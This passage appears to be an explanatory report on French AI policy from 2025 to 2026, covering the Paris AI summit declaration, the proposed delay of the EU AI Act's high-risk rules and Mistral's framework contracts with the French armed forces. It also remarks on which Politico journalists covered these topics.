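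About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned Europeans against excessive regulation and said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Removing most of the safety content did not persuade the United States to sign, and it may have made it easier for Britain to refuse.

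Kayali has no traceable byline on Politico's summit coverage, and by then she was covering defence. Her colleague Océane Herrero is a more obvious name to look for.

Nine months later, France followed up on the promise of simpler rules. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, it joined Germany in supporting a twelve-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. One practical reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The next day the European Commission proposed a longer delay. The rules would apply once the standards and other support were ready, or by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

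The Commission had put the delay in a package with other amendments to the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes*, reported in January that the French government was looking for allies to separate the two. The delay had to become law before August to be of any use, but more substantial changes would take longer to negotiate, and France wanted time for them. Other governments doubted that splitting the package was the best approach. The high-risk rules are the part of the Act that regulates uses of AI, the approach France had defended in 2023. Its support for delaying them suggests that regulating models was never its only objection.

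### Mistral and the armed forces

Kayali's present beat overlaps with French AI policy on military AI. In 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces created an agency, AMIAD, to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces. In March 2025, a month after the summit and the defence talks held alongside it, the ministry announced a partnership between AMIAD and Mistral. The partnership covered research on robotics, automation, models that handle images as well as text, and models small enough to run on board military equipment. It also aimed to turn some of the results into products for the French forces.

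Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* describes a larger agreement that followed, a three-year framework that the ministry formally awarded to Mistral in December 2025. The agreement, which AMIAD oversees, covers foundation models, AI assistants and tools for searching and analysing documents. The ministry made it public on 8 January 2026, when Leo Marchandon of Reuters reported that it was open to all the armed forces and to several public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service.

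A framework agreement like this sets the terms on which these bodies can order products, but it does not show how much they will buy or whether the tools will do more than help staff officers with paperwork. Army Recognition mentions faster operational decisions in its headline, but the products it lists are mostly general office and analysis software. The same model could summarise a maintenance manual or an intelligence report, though there is much less room for error with intelligence.

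Where the software runs is central to the deal. A company that uses a chatbot over the internet sends its questions and documents to somebody else's computers. Mistral said it would install its systems on France's own infrastructure, so the ministry can keep the model and the data on machines it controls. This avoids the problem French lawmakers had raised about the American Cloud Act, and it is a stronger argument for a national supplier than any made in the 2023 lobbying. Some dependence remains, since the processors that run such models are still mostly American designs.

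The AI Act covers the general models that Mistral sells to civilian customers, but its military exemption applies once the ministry adapts one for the armed forces alone. The safeguards then depend on French law and on AMIAD. The agency's two jobs can therefore conflict, because it is supposed to spread AI quickly through the ministry and also oversees the main contract for doing so.

The policy has since become more explicit. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes an effort to train sensitive models without foreign providers and to build AI into French platforms such as the Rafale fighter. On 19 June 2026 the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an essential security interest, according to AASSDN's *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026). She wanted the ministry to control such systems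 from design to deployment and linked the decision to the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. The EU treaties let governments depart from normal market rules to protect essential security interests in arms production and trade, so the designation may make it easier to favour French suppliers.

As a defence correspondent in Paris who follows weapons programmes, Kayali would have good reason to write about all this, and of the four subjects it is the one she seems most likely to have covered. However, no article by her on it has turned up. Pieter Haeck and Laurens Cerulus conducted Politico's interview with Mensch in April 2026.
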